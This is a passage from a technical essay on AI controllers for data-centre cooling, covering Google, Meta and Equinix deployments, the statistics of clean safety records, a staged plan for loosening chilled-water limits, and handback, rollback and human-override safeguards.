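Their graph labels the test "ML Control", but people made the changes. Jim Gao, who later left to run Phaidra, which sells AI controllers for industrial plants, describes the pilot in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. The pilot covered a couple of data centres, where experts reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. At a site in Iowa, the recommendations looked so strange that Gao and the operators thought the system had learned the wrong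 thing. They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use fell sharply.

Gao also says the system kept to the limits already in force, including the temperature range, the restrictions on starting and stopping chillers, and the minimum pump speeds. If so, the 40% came from better choices within those limits. However, this is his recollection, and he now has a commercial interest in the technology.

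Advisory mode is the first stage at which the controller's choices affect the full-sized plant, but only if people accept them. If the operators in Iowa had refused the strange recommendations, the system would have had no data on the settings that most needed testing. A good safety record in this stage is also partly due to people turning down bad advice, and it may not last once they stop checking.

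Gao recalls operators growing tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes for new instructions. That would be 96 messages a day, and if each took five minutes to check and carry out, they would take someone eight hours. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked for the same savings without the manual work.

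Operators had learned from the advice, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines. An operator could write a practice like that into the rule-based sequence and keep that part of the saving without an AI controller.

The evidence for the 40% figure is thin. Evans and Gao show a single day, which they call typical, on which PUE fell when the recommendations were switched on and rose when they were switched off. This is reasonable evidence that the settings made a difference, but they don't report how many days they tested or how they allowed for the weather. They also don't mention excluding any settling time after each switch, whereas Luo and colleagues excluded two hours.

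*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Evans and Gao had promised to publish an explanation of the method. The closest later accounts describe a server-floor experiment by Lazic and colleagues, which used a separate system, and trials by Luo and colleagues, which adapted the data-centre method to other buildings. Neither reproduces the 40% result. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls that result the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own sites.

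### Google's move to direct control

Before Google could act on the operators' request, its engineers had to find out whether cloud software could safely operate large machines. Gao remembers standing in a 90 MW data centre while a colleague submitted a code change on a laptop and a chiller the size of a bus started up beside them. This tested the connection between the software and the equipment without relying on the AI to choose well. It makes sense to test the connection and the AI separately, because if both are new, engineers can't easily tell a bad decision from a garbled command.

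In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced that the AI was directly controlling the cooling at several Google data centres, under the operators' supervision and with eight safety mechanisms. They had deliberately restricted it to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting that this would reduce the savings. According to Gao, the advisory pilot had used the plant's ordinary limits. Google therefore seems to have tightened the limits when it stopped asking people to approve each action. This was sensible, because the limits now had to stop mistakes that a person might have caught.

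Gamble and Gao measure the results in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton means removing about 3.5 kW of heat. Compared with the period before AI control, electricity use per ton was 12% lower at launch and around 30% lower nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. A plant that needed 0.60 kW per ton before AI control would have needed about 0.53 kW at launch and 0.42 kW nine months later.

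Gamble and Gao attribute the gain in this curve to more data, not to looser limits, which they discuss only as a future step. Their explanation is plausible, since Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow over the months of a trial, but the graph isn't enough to establish it.

One is that the graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, and Gamble and Gao don't explain which months it includes at the start. Suppose the plants ran 12% better than the baseline in the year before launch, thanks to the recommendations, and 36% better in every month afterwards. After nine months, the average would be

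(3 × 12% + 9 × 36%) / 12 = 30%

The line would climb from 12% to 30% although the controller had not improved at all since its first day.

Cold weather may also have contributed by allowing savings that were not available at launch. The curve runs from September to July, and one of Google's operators praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water.

The count of training examples is also hard to interpret. A plant that added one example with each five-minute decision would produce about 79,000 in nine months, and a hundred such plants would produce about 8 million. The graph shows an increase of nearly 70 million, so Google was probably counting several examples per decision or including data from elsewhere. More examples do not necessarily mean the controller had tried many more settings.

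The 30% can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016 either. The two figures use different measures and baselines, and probably different sets of sites, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the narrower limits reduced the savings.

### Direct control of a small part

An operator can keep the first trial of direct control small by limiting the number of settings, machines or sites. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre region, where the system directly controlled one setting, the amount of air that the supply fans deliver. The data centres there cool their servers with outside air and evaporating water. The permitted air temperature stayed at 65–85 °F (18–29 °C) and the permitted relative humidity at 13–80%.

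The engineers trained the controller by starting a simulator from real past conditions and trying many airflow settings for each. The controller learned from the settings that gave the best results. The simulator could also create conditions missing from the records, including rare ones.

Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. The pilot cut fan energy by an average of 20% over a couple of years. This requires only about 7% less airflow, because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed. Water use fell by only 4%, because airflow affects water use only when the air needs evaporative cooling or extra moisture.

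Meta plotted the AI's airflow over one week beside the setpoint calculated by the old rules. This reverses shadow mode, since the AI was in control and the rules only calculated. The comparison accounts well for weather and server load, but if Meta also used it to work out the saving, it may overstate the AI's benefit. The old rules set the airflow partly from the temperature and pressure in the cold aisle. When the AI supplies less air, the pressure drops, and the rules may then calculate a higher airflow than they would have if they had been in control throughout. Running the two controllers on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

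Equinix limited its first deployment to several of its data centres. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, a 2026 company post by Benitez, describes a learning system that makes small changes to air temperature and humidity. A software gateway blocks any change that would take the site outside its safe range, and other changes take effect without human approval. The company is considering a broader rollout.

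Benitez reports a saving of 900 MWh a year (about 100 kW on average) at a site in Frankfurt and a 10% improvement in annual PUE at one in Singapore. He gives no test method. It is also unclear whether the 10% applies to PUE itself or only to the overhead. A site that started at a PUE of 1.5 would fall to 1.35 in the first case and 1.45 in the second. Equinix also spent $36 million replacing equipment at 79 sites, and Benitez doesn't say whether these two were among them.

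The gateway also sends its rejections back to the model, so that the model learns not to make similar recommendations. This should reduce the number of rejected actions, but if Equinix later widened the limits, the model might go on avoiding settings that had become acceptable. The company might then conclude that the wider limits had no benefit, even though the model had never tried the newly allowed settings.

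A small deployment can show how the controller behaves when its actions change the conditions it must respond to, but the rest of the plant may hide its mistakes. Suppose the AI runs four of the ten cooling units in a hall and cuts their cooling by 20%. The other six, still under their local controls, can make up the difference by increasing their cooling by about 13%. The temperature stays normal and the four units use less energy, so the trial looks safe and efficient even if the hall as a whole saves nothing. Once the AI runs all ten units, no others are left to compensate. An operator should therefore measure the whole plant's energy use from the start, and check how hard the other units are working before giving the AI control of them.

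### Wider direct control

Extending control to the whole plant tests whether the controller can manage equipment when none of the neighbouring equipment is controlled independently. It can also reveal savings that controlling a small part could not, such as those from sharing the load evenly across every fan.

Extending control to more sites tests whether a model works beyond the data centre it was tuned for. Evans and Gao warned in 2016 that it may not, because each data centre has its own design and surroundings. Meta hoped to avoid this problem with its simulator, which can model a building that has no operating history and so allow a quick start at a new data centre.

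Meta has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, which is good evidence that it trusts the system. However, Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports savings only for the pilot and does not say how many sites the extension covers, so there is only weak evidence that the savings carried over.

A controller that runs a whole site may never have operated during a record heatwave, with a failed chiller on a busy afternoon or with a hall full of new servers. More months of ordinary operation add little evidence about how it would handle such events, so engineers need to keep testing its responses in simulation and on the rig after it goes live. A second site also needs its own period in shadow mode, because a good record at the first doesn't show that the second site's sensors are connected correctly.

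## Deciding when a limit may be loosened

An AI controller can progress from simulation to direct control of a whole plant without any change to its limits. Loosening them is a separate decision, and published accounts contain little detail about how operators make it.

### What operators have documented

While working with Trane, Luo and colleagues loosened several limits because they were stricter than anyone had intended. Together they also worked to resolve the conflicts between limits that had sometimes left the controller with no permitted action.

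The team found other mistakes by regularly comparing the AI's decisions with those of the rule-based sequence. Several times, the AI would have chosen the same action as the rules, but the limits barred it from doing so. The team and Trane relaxed those limits too.

This comparison is a good basis for a first loosening step. It identifies a limit that affects the AI's choices, so loosening it might save energy, and it shows that the plant has already run beyond that limit. But the rules may have done this only in particular conditions. If they ran a single chiller on winter nights, that doesn't justify letting the AI do so on a July afternoon. The AI may also run the plant beyond the old limit far more often than the rules did. A plant whose rules supplied water at 47 °F (8.3 °C) for ten hours a year has barely tested that temperature, and an AI controller might choose it for thousands of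 hours. The operator should therefore write the original conditions into the new limit.

Luo and colleagues don't say which limits they relaxed, how far they moved them or how much energy this saved. Savings grew during one trial, and looser limits may have contributed if the team relaxed them while the trial was running.

In the trials, engineers were correcting bad limits. Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), a post written as the diary of a fictional data-centre operator, instead describes widening the limits after a period of good performance. For the first few months of AI control, the setpoint limits stay well inside those in the customer's contract. The AI soon runs near the edges of its range, and the operator expects to loosen the limits after "a few months of stable control". In later entries, the limits are closer to the contract's, and PUE has fallen by at least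 0.05.

Phaidra says that it made up the entries but that they echo conversations with people in the industry. The diary is therefore evidence of what one vendor recommends, and its PUE figure is made up. The fictional operator also predicts that new sites will need fewer limits, because engineers push the equipment much harder during commissioning than in ordinary operation. A controller could learn more from a few weeks of such data than from a year of routine operation. If so, the number of months a site has been running is a poor measure of how much evidence it has.

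### What a clean record shows

Suppose a hall runs for 90 days without breaking a limit, and each day has the same independent chance p of a breach. The chance of 90 clean days in a row is (1 − p)^90, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.3%. If p were any higher, such a clean record would be unlikely. For n clean days, the 95% upper bound is approximately

p ≤ 3/n

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00. A daily chance of 3.3% would mean about 12 breaches a year. To bring the bound down to one breach a year, the hall would need about three years of clean operation.

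Sensors that report every five minutes produce 25,920 readings in 90 days, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.012%. This smaller figure does not mean the hall is safer, because it applies to each reading, and 288 readings a day at 0.012% each still add up to 3.3% a day. It is also misleading to treat 0.012% as the share of time that the hall could spend over its limit. That would be about an hour a year if the readings were independent, but a hall that is too warm at 14:00 is probably still too warm at 14:05. If each breach lasted all day, the same clean record would be consistent with 12 days a year over the limit.

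Medical researchers have the same problem when they treat the same patients repeatedly. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, found no adverse events related to 10,249 dental treatments of 2,424 children. With no events to analyse, they could not measure how strongly each child's results were correlated, so they calculated the bound for three levels of correlation. The formula gives 0.03% if every treatment counts separately and 0.12% if only the number of children counts.

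For levels in between, statisticians often divide the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of readings in each day and r is the correlation between them. With 288 readings a day, a correlation of only 0.1 makes 25,920 readings equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.012% to 0.34%.

Days may not be independent either, since a heatwave or a blocked filter can last all week. If each week counts as one trial, 13 clean weeks leave an upper bound of about 21% on the weekly chance of a breach. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult conditions tend to arrive together, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. They find that assuming independence sometimes makes a safety claim too optimistic, and that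 each failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. Even if days are independent, a single breach raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hall would need 142 days to reach the same bound as 90 clean days.

A record can also look clean because nobody could have noticed the breaches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a drug trial reports none. In a data hall, a single sensor could miss a hot corner, and an hourly average could hide a ten-minute peak. The software may also have returned control to the rules fifteen times when a breach was close, in which case the clean record is partly due to the rules. An operator should report how often this happened alongside the number of breaches.

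The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out what engineers already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to include this knowledge openly than to omit it for the sake of caution. If engineers judged a plant's earlier history to be equivalent to 300 clean days, the bound after another 90 would be about 3/390, or 0.8% a day. The 300 is hard to defend, however, because years of safe operation under fixed rules deserve little weight if the plant never ran at the settings the AI now chooses.

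Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much further operation a clean record can justify. Their main example is self-driving vehicles. They start with the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault that could ever cause an accident. If it does have a fault, they assume whatever failure rate would make the clean record most misleading. Their results give these periods after 90 clean days:

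| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Further period with 95% confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 days |
| 72% | 45 days |
| 82% | 90 days |
| 92% | 450 days |

If the further period is also clean, it supports a longer one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to new aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a fleet will be safe for its whole life, but they may give enough confidence in its safety for the first six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

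This reasoning is weaker for a learned cooling controller, because few engineers could be 82% sure that it has no fault. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for very simple systems, such as a separate safety monitor. They also assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so strictly speaking, each day's record belonged to a different system. An operator who wants to use a clean record as evidence should freeze the model while building that record, or show that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

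### Weather and settings that the record leaves out

A clean record also applies only to the conditions in which the plant ran. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict safety in winter, but for cooling it is more dangerous to use winter operation to predict safety in summer. If 90 clean days include only six hot ones, the upper bound on the chance of a failure on a hot day is about 39%.

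Luo and colleagues ran their trials while the weather was changing between warm and cool. They argue that this exposed the controller to varied conditions and made them more confident that it would work all year. This timing is sensible for a three-month trial, but it leaves out some of the most extreme weather. An operator can reduce this problem by counting clean days separately for each combination of weather and server load, and loosening the limit only for combinations that have enough clean days.

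The other gap is harder to close, because safe operation inside the old limit never tests the new one. Suppose the valves on a hall's cooling coils are 60% open when the chilled water is at 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the water is warmer, the valves open further to keep the air at the same temperature. Once they are fully open, any more warming of the water also warms the air. A year of records at 45 °F could be free of problems and still not show the water temperature at which the valves are fully open.

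Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence an old operating record provides in new conditions. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free short driving scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's confidence that the car is safe enough from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

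Loosening a limit is a worse case than this, because a warmer limit brings the hall closer to overheating. Nobody could claim to be 90% confident that the new limit is no more dangerous than the old one. The old record is still useful for things that depend little on the limit, such as whether the sensors report reliably, commands reach the chillers and handback works. It can also show how far readings tend to exceed the forecasts.

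Evidence about a new limit has to come from operating at that limit. Engineers can raise the setpoint for a few hours while staff watch, then lower it again and examine the results. SafeOpt is one way to choose how far each test may go. Engineers learn far more from measuring temperatures and valve positions in these tests than from counting days without a breach, because a reading can show that the hall is close to a breach before one happens. A site that only counts days has to take the full risk before it learns how large that risk is.

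### Measuring the saving

A looser limit reduces the safety margin, so it should save enough energy to be worthwhile. An operator can get a rough estimate of the saving before changing anything by having the software record, whenever it rejects a lower-energy action because of a particular limit, how much less energy that action was forecast to use. These forecasts are likely to be optimistic, so they are more useful for choosing which limit to loosen than for predicting the saving.

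The simplest way to measure the real saving is to compare energy use before and after the change. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a whole building. Engineers record its energy use for a period such as a year, fit a function that predicts that use from weather and other outside factors, and compare the prediction with actual use after the change. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the function. According to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), even the best building models often have errors of 15% or more, which is about the size of the savings researchers hope to find in such studies. A one-degree change in chilled-water temperature will probably save much less than that.

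Alternating between the old and new limits is better. The alternate-day design of the Trane trials works just as well for comparing two limits under one AI controller, with the same matching for weather and load. Because a week has an odd number of days, each limit is also tested on every day of the week once a fortnight. The operator should change only one limit during the test, or they can't know which change saved the energy.

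Such a test takes longer than many operators would expect. If daily energy use still varies randomly by 5% after matching for weather and load, measuring the difference to within 2% takes about 48 days at each limit, and measuring it to within 1% takes about 190. Alternating between the limits helps when errors are similar from one day to the next, because neighbouring days are then fairer to compare. If the correlation between successive days is 0.5, the number of days needed falls to about a third of these figures for an alternating test and roughly triples for a before-and-after comparison.

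A large energy saving can be detected sooner. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) compares 8 days under a learning-based predictive controller with 22 days under a building's ordinary one. It estimates each controller's energy use at every outdoor temperature to reduce the effect of weather on the comparison. The new controller saved 1.53 MWh a day, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). In *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) recommend significance tests of this kind because weather and occupancy never repeat exactly. The tests can't show whether the saving would continue in another season.

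A trial in one part of a building can also overstate the saving. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) traces this to heat that flows between the part under test and its neighbours. If an operator lets one hall run warmer, some of its heat passes through the walls, and the cooling units next door have to remove it. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* surveys 12 trials of heating and cooling controllers. Those that compared measured results in whole buildings reported average cost savings of 15%, while those that controlled only part of a building reported an average of 36%. This fits the heat-flow explanation, but the buildings and controllers differed, so heat flow may explain only some of the gap.

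More training data can save energy during the same months as a looser limit. Google's savings curve can't separate gains from data from other causes, because it gives only one total for each date. An operator can separate them by keeping a copy of an earlier model and running three combinations in turn. These figures are illustrative, for matched weather and load:

| Model | Limit | Average plant power |
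|---|---|---|
| March | 45 °F | 500 kW |
| June | 45 °F | 485 kW |
| June | 46 °F | 475 kW |

The new limit saved 10 kW and the better model saved 15 kW, so comparing March directly with June would wrongly attribute all 25 kW to the limit. The test does not run the March model at 46 °F because that model has no data from the new range, and relying on its forecasts there may be unsafe.

### Five steps for one setpoint

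The following sequence combines these arguments for a hypothetical air-cooled data centre and is not an industry standard. The limit is the highest chilled-water temperature the AI may request, and the software applies the same cap to the main supply sensor. The limit starts at 45 °F, as in one example from the Trane trials.

At 52 °F (11.1 °C), fully open coils could only just cool the hall at full load, so this is the hard limit. Subtracting 0.5 °F for sensor error, 1 °F for forecast error and 1.5 °F for overshoot during handback gives 49 °F (9.4 °C), the highest limit the AI can have without new equipment or a better forecast.

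| New limit | Evidence required | Added monitoring | Return to the previous limit if | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 °F (7.8 °C) | Both water sensors agree with a calibrated third; the rules have already run the plant at 46 °F | Gap between the two sensors | The gap exceeds 0.5 °F | Operations manager |
| 47 °F (8.3 °C), only in mild weather and below 60% load | Staffed tests on five days, with no coil valve more than 75% open | Position of every coil valve | Any valve is more than 85% open | Operations manager and controls engineer |
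| 47 °F in all conditions | Staffed tests on ten hot or busy days; ride-through time at least 1.5 times the chillers' restart time | Warmest server intake in each row | Any intake exceeds 25 °C | Facility manager |
| 48 °F (8.9 °C) | A measured saving from the move to 47 °F; overshoot below 1.5 °F in trial handbacks | Energy use of the whole site and of the server fans | The saving disappears, or overshoot exceeds 1.5 °F | Facility manager |
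| 49 °F (9.4 °C) | A full summer at 48 °F; a test at high load with one chiller off; a review of the hard limit and allowances | Spare chiller capacity | A reading exceeds 49 °F, or spare capacity falls below one chiller | Facility manager and an independent engineer |

**46 °F.** The sensors have to come first, because the 2 °F disagreement in the Trane trials was twice the size of this step. The trigger of 0.5 °F matches the allowance for sensor error, so a larger gap means the margin calculation no longer holds. The remaining evidence comes from the plant's history of running at 46 °F under the rules. Luo and colleagues also used operating history when they relaxed their limits. An operations manager can approve the step alone because the plant has run this way before and can quickly return to 45 °F.

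**47 °F in mild conditions.** This step takes the plant outside the range the rules have used, so it needs deliberate tests. Five days are far too few to show that breaches are rare, but enough to measure how far the valves open as the water warms. Stopping the tests when a valve is 75% open, and the live system at 85%, leaves room for the load to rise before a valve is fully open. A controls engineer should also approve this step, because judging the valve response and the forecasts takes technical knowledge that an operations manager may not have.

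**47 °F in all conditions.** Hot weather tests whether the chillers can keep up, and a heavy load tests the coils. Ten days without a problem would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of one each day, so the tests again depend on measured temperatures and on staff who can step in.

Warmer water also stores less cooling for an emergency. If the pipes hold 50 cubic metres and the hall produces 1 MW of heat, each extra degree Fahrenheit shortens the ride-through time by nearly two minutes, provided the pumps keep running. The factor of 1.5 allows for a slow restart. An alarm at 25 °C leaves a 2 °C margin below a hard limit of 27 °C at the server intakes, and the row-by-row readings show hot spots that an average would hide. The facility manager should decide whether to loosen the limit, because overheating on a busy day could breach customers' contracts.

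**48 °F.** The site should give up more margin only if the previous step saved energy. Savings can shrink or reverse as pumps and fans work harder to make up for warmer water, and a meter on the cooling plant alone would miss any extra power that the server fans use. The overshoot has to stay below 1.5 °F because the ceiling of 49 °F depends on that figure. The limit should come down at once if the overshoot is too large, but if savings don't appear, the site can first collect enough data to measure them. The facility manager again makes the decision, since someone has to weigh the energy saved against the lost margin. As with the 47 °F limit, the new limit should start in mild conditions.

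Raising the limit to 49 °F uses up all the margin that the calculation allows, so an error in the hard limit or the allowances would matter most at this step. A full summer at 48 °F covers the weather in which the chillers have the least spare capacity, and switching one off shows whether the others can keep up. Operators should therefore monitor spare capacity and lower the limit before a single failure could warm the hall. The people who ran the earlier steps will probably want to finish the sequence, so an engineer from outside the project should check their figures.

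Fixing the ceiling at the start prevents a series of small steps from going too far. A move from 49 °F to 50 °F would look no larger than any earlier step.

### Waiting periods or evidence gates

The fictional operator in Phaidra's diary waits a few months before loosening the limits. The sequence above instead uses gates, which open when the site has collected particular evidence, however long that takes.

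A fixed wait is easy to understand and hard to manipulate. A manager who needs to show savings by the end of the quarter can't claim that 40 days of operation are 90. Waiting also gives slow problems, such as sensor drift or dirty heat exchangers, time to appear. A list of required tests might miss these problems because nobody thought of them. The wait also lets operators get used to the controller.

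A waiting period can pass without producing any evidence that a limit is safe to loosen. If cool weather keeps the controller away from its upper temperature limit for three months, operators learn almost nothing about how it behaves near that limit. A rule could instead require, for example, 200 hours of operation within half a degree of the limit before it is loosened. The rule could also let a site loosen the limit early if it has run thorough tests, but not if it has only waited.

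Gates can go wrong when they treat a measured success rate as the true rate. A controller that passes 19 of 20 tests has a measured success rate of 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) proposes approving a learned controller only when the evidence gives enough confidence that it meets the required reliability. The method sets a minimum amount of evidence, after which it can also reject a poor controller early. When a controller is close to the required reliability, the method is much more cautious than a gate that uses only the success rate.

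Repeatedly checking whether a system has passed the test for loosening a limit makes a false pass more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false pass when checked once, checking it ten times as the data build up raises the chance of at least one false pass to about 19%. The operator should therefore decide in advance when to check, or use a test designed for repeated checks.

It is probably better to require both a short minimum wait and a gate, and to rely mainly on the gate. The wait guards against problems that nobody listed, and two to four weeks at each step might be enough for many of them. Seasonal evidence needs its own gate, because a short wait in spring can't replace evidence from a hot week in July. Tightening a limit should require neither, since a delay could leave the hall at risk.

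### Whether some limits should never move

There is a strong case for never loosening some limits. These include a manufacturer's minimum time between chiller starts, the minimum flow that keeps a chiller from freezing, and the temperature promised in a contract. Breaking one could destroy equipment or end the contract, and good operating records can't show that such an event is rare enough. By the 3/n rule, it would take 300 years of clean operation to show that a breach happens less than once a century.

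However, the people who set these limits can make mistakes. ASHRAE widened its recommended temperature range in 2008, and the managers in the Trane trials wrote limits that their plants could not follow. A site may also replace its chillers or renegotiate a contract. A limit that nobody is allowed to question could waste energy for decades, or stay too loose after the equipment has aged.

These positions are compatible if the reason for changing a limit determines whether the change is allowed. An AI controller's good record should never justify moving a hard limit, because it covers only operation within that limit. New equipment, a new contract or new advice from the manufacturer can justify moving it. Engineers should review such changes separately, without counting the energy the AI might save, and then recalculate the AI's limits from the new hard limit.

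## Monitoring, handback and rollback

Whenever operators loosen the AI's limits, they assume that the site can take control back from the AI before a small error becomes a large one. The site has three possible responses, each broader than the last. The software can refuse a single action, which takes seconds. The local controller can return control to the rule-based sequence (a handback), which takes minutes. The operator can restore tighter limits or an older model (a rollback), which may take hours or days and affects every later decision.

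Handback and rollback solve different problems. Rolling back to last month's model won't cool a hall that is overheating now, and a handback alone leaves the AI able to make the same mistake when it resumes control.

### What should trigger each response

The table matches common problems to responses. It is a suggestion, not an industry standard.

| Event | Immediate response | What follows |
|---|---|---|
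| The forecast for an action breaks a limit | Refuse the action | Handback after several refusals in a row |
| No action satisfies all the limits | Handback | Engineers look for limits that conflict |
| A reading passes its limit by more than a set tolerance | Handback | Rollback to the previous limit |
| Instructions stop arriving | Handback after two missed instructions | Nothing more, if only the link failed |
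| An important sensor is silent, stuck or implausible | Handback | Repair, and removal of the bad readings from the training data |
| Forecast errors grow, but readings stay within limits | None | Rollback of the model or the limits |
| An operator is uneasy | Handback | A review of the decisions that caused concern |

Refusals by the local controller are routine when the software can choose another action from a list. They are riskier when the AI proposes only one action, because the plant then usually keeps its old settings. If the controller refused every instruction for an hour while the servers' load rose, the plant would spend that hour on settings meant for a lighter load.

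The limits need a tolerance because some readings will always be higher than forecast. In the trials with Trane, the AI lost control if it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, but Luo and colleagues don't give the amount. The earlier margin calculation suggests one. It let the AI accept forecasts up to 24.7 °C and allowed 0.8 °C for prediction error, so the highest expected reading is 25.5 °C. Above that, sensor error and overshoot during the handback could take the true temperature past the hard limit of 27 °C.

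Old sensor data can hide a breach. The software in the Trane trials filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings from a set look-back period. This is harmless for outdoor humidity, which changes slowly. But in the earlier example of a hall that warms by one degree every 40 seconds after a total loss of cooling, a temperature from five minutes ago could be 7.5 °C too low. Critical temperatures need a much shorter look-back period, and the local controller should check them every few seconds, not every five minutes.

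Automatic checks also miss some faults. Luo and colleagues found a few bad sensors only by watching the system closely or by noticing that the AI had lost control of the plant. An unexplained handback is therefore a good reason to inspect the sensors.

Growing forecast errors give a slower warning. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, and they recover at once when someone cleans them. The software that passes the AI's instructions to the equipment can also change, as it did several times during the Trane trials. Either change can make an accurate model inaccurate. If forecasts are on average 0.1 °C too low in May and 0.4 °C too low in July, the average error in July uses half of the 0.8 °C allowance, leaving only the other half for random error. The operator can roll back at that point, while every reading is still within its limit.

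The timing of the errors helps to show what to roll back. If they began after a retraining, the obvious choice is to restore the older model. If they began after a limit was loosened, it is to restore the tighter limit. An older model is unlikely to help when the plant itself has changed, because that model's training data are even further out of date.

Restoring a tighter limit can also leave the AI without a permitted action. Suppose the chilled-water setpoint is 47 °F (8.3 °C) and the operator restores a cap of 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the AI may change the setpoint by only 0.5 °F at a time, every permitted change leaves the setpoint above the cap. It is safer to hand control to the rule-based controls first, let the water settle at 45 °F, and then restart the AI under the restored cap.

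An operator who feels uneasy shouldn't have to prove that something is wrong before switching the AI off. DeepMind and Trane could each switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Doing so will sometimes be a mistake, as it would have been at Google's site in Iowa, where strange recommendations turned out to save energy. But if the AI saves 200 kW, switching it off for twelve hours wastes only 2.4 MWh, which costs about $190 at $80 per MWh.

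### Google's eight mechanisms

When Google gave its AI direct control of cooling in 2018, Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms. They describe most of them in a single sentence, so the last two columns of this table are largely inference:

| Mechanism | Failure it covers | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which drops low-confidence actions | An action with a poorly known effect | A forecast that is confident and wrong |
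| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | A faulty or garbled instruction | The same wrong limit in both layers |
| Continuous monitoring for breaches | A breach that the forecasts missed | A sensor that reads low |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach | People reacting too slowly | A breach that monitoring missed |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | Sudden changes in the plant | An emergency that needs a fast change |
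| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | A lost connection | A working connection that carries old data |
| Rules as a backup | An AI that is unavailable or switched off | Failed equipment, or rules that are out of date |
| Human override, which always takes priority | Any problem that a person notices | Nobody noticing in time |

The second check, on site, can catch faults that a check in the cloud can't, such as a bug in the cloud software or an error in transmission. The data centre's own control system compares each instruction with its own limits before the instruction reaches the chillers. This also leaves the site's operators in charge of the final limits. But the two checks protect against a wrong limit only if people set the limits for each one separately. If someone typed 54 °F instead of 45 °F in one list and a colleague copied it into the other, both checks would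 allow water that was far too warm.

A faulty sensor could defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose the main water sensor reads 2 °F low, showing 45 °F when the water is at 47 °F. The AI can still assign high confidence to its forecasts, because it was trained on data from the same sensor. Monitoring detects no breach, so the automatic failover never starts. The backup rules may rely on the same reading, and the operator's screen shows it too. The on-site check can still help if it also caps the setpoint sent to the chillers.

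A heat balance, which compares the heat removed by the water with the power used by the servers, can expose this kind of fault. Water removes heat in proportion to its flow and its temperature rise, so in a hall that produces 1 MW, a flow of 24 litres a second should warm by about 10 °C. If the supply sensor reads 1.1 °C (2 °F) low, the water appears to warm by 11.1 °C, and the calculated heat is about 11% higher than the metered server power. The power meters belong to a separate system, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both measurements. Flow meters also have errors, so a sudden change in the gap between the two figures is a better trigger than the size of the gap.

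A power fault that stops the chillers may also stop the network equipment that connects the site to the cloud. The local controller must therefore be able to detect that messages have stopped and run the plant without outside instructions.

### The switch in the Trane trials

In the system that Luo and colleagues describe, the rule-based sequence ran the plant by default. The AI controller began sending recommendations when it was ready, but they had no effect on the plant until an operator flipped a switch in the building's control system.

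Control went back to the rules automatically after an intolerable breach, or if the AI produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting limits. DeepMind or Trane could also disable the AI by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

The switch from AI control to the rules is automatic, but a person must restore AI control. If both changes were automatic, an AI controller with a bad model could let a hall get too warm, hand over to the rules while the hall cooled, then take over and warm it again. The plant might repeat this cycle many times, starting and stopping equipment each time. Requiring a person to restore the AI prevents this and gives someone a chance to find the cause.

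If an operator must restart AI control after an exit, an exit at 2 a.m. may last until the day shift arrives. A tired operator may also restart it without investigating, which removes most of the protection. The data centre could require a written reason for each restart, and a rollback if the AI loses control twice for the same reason.

### One handback, minute by minute

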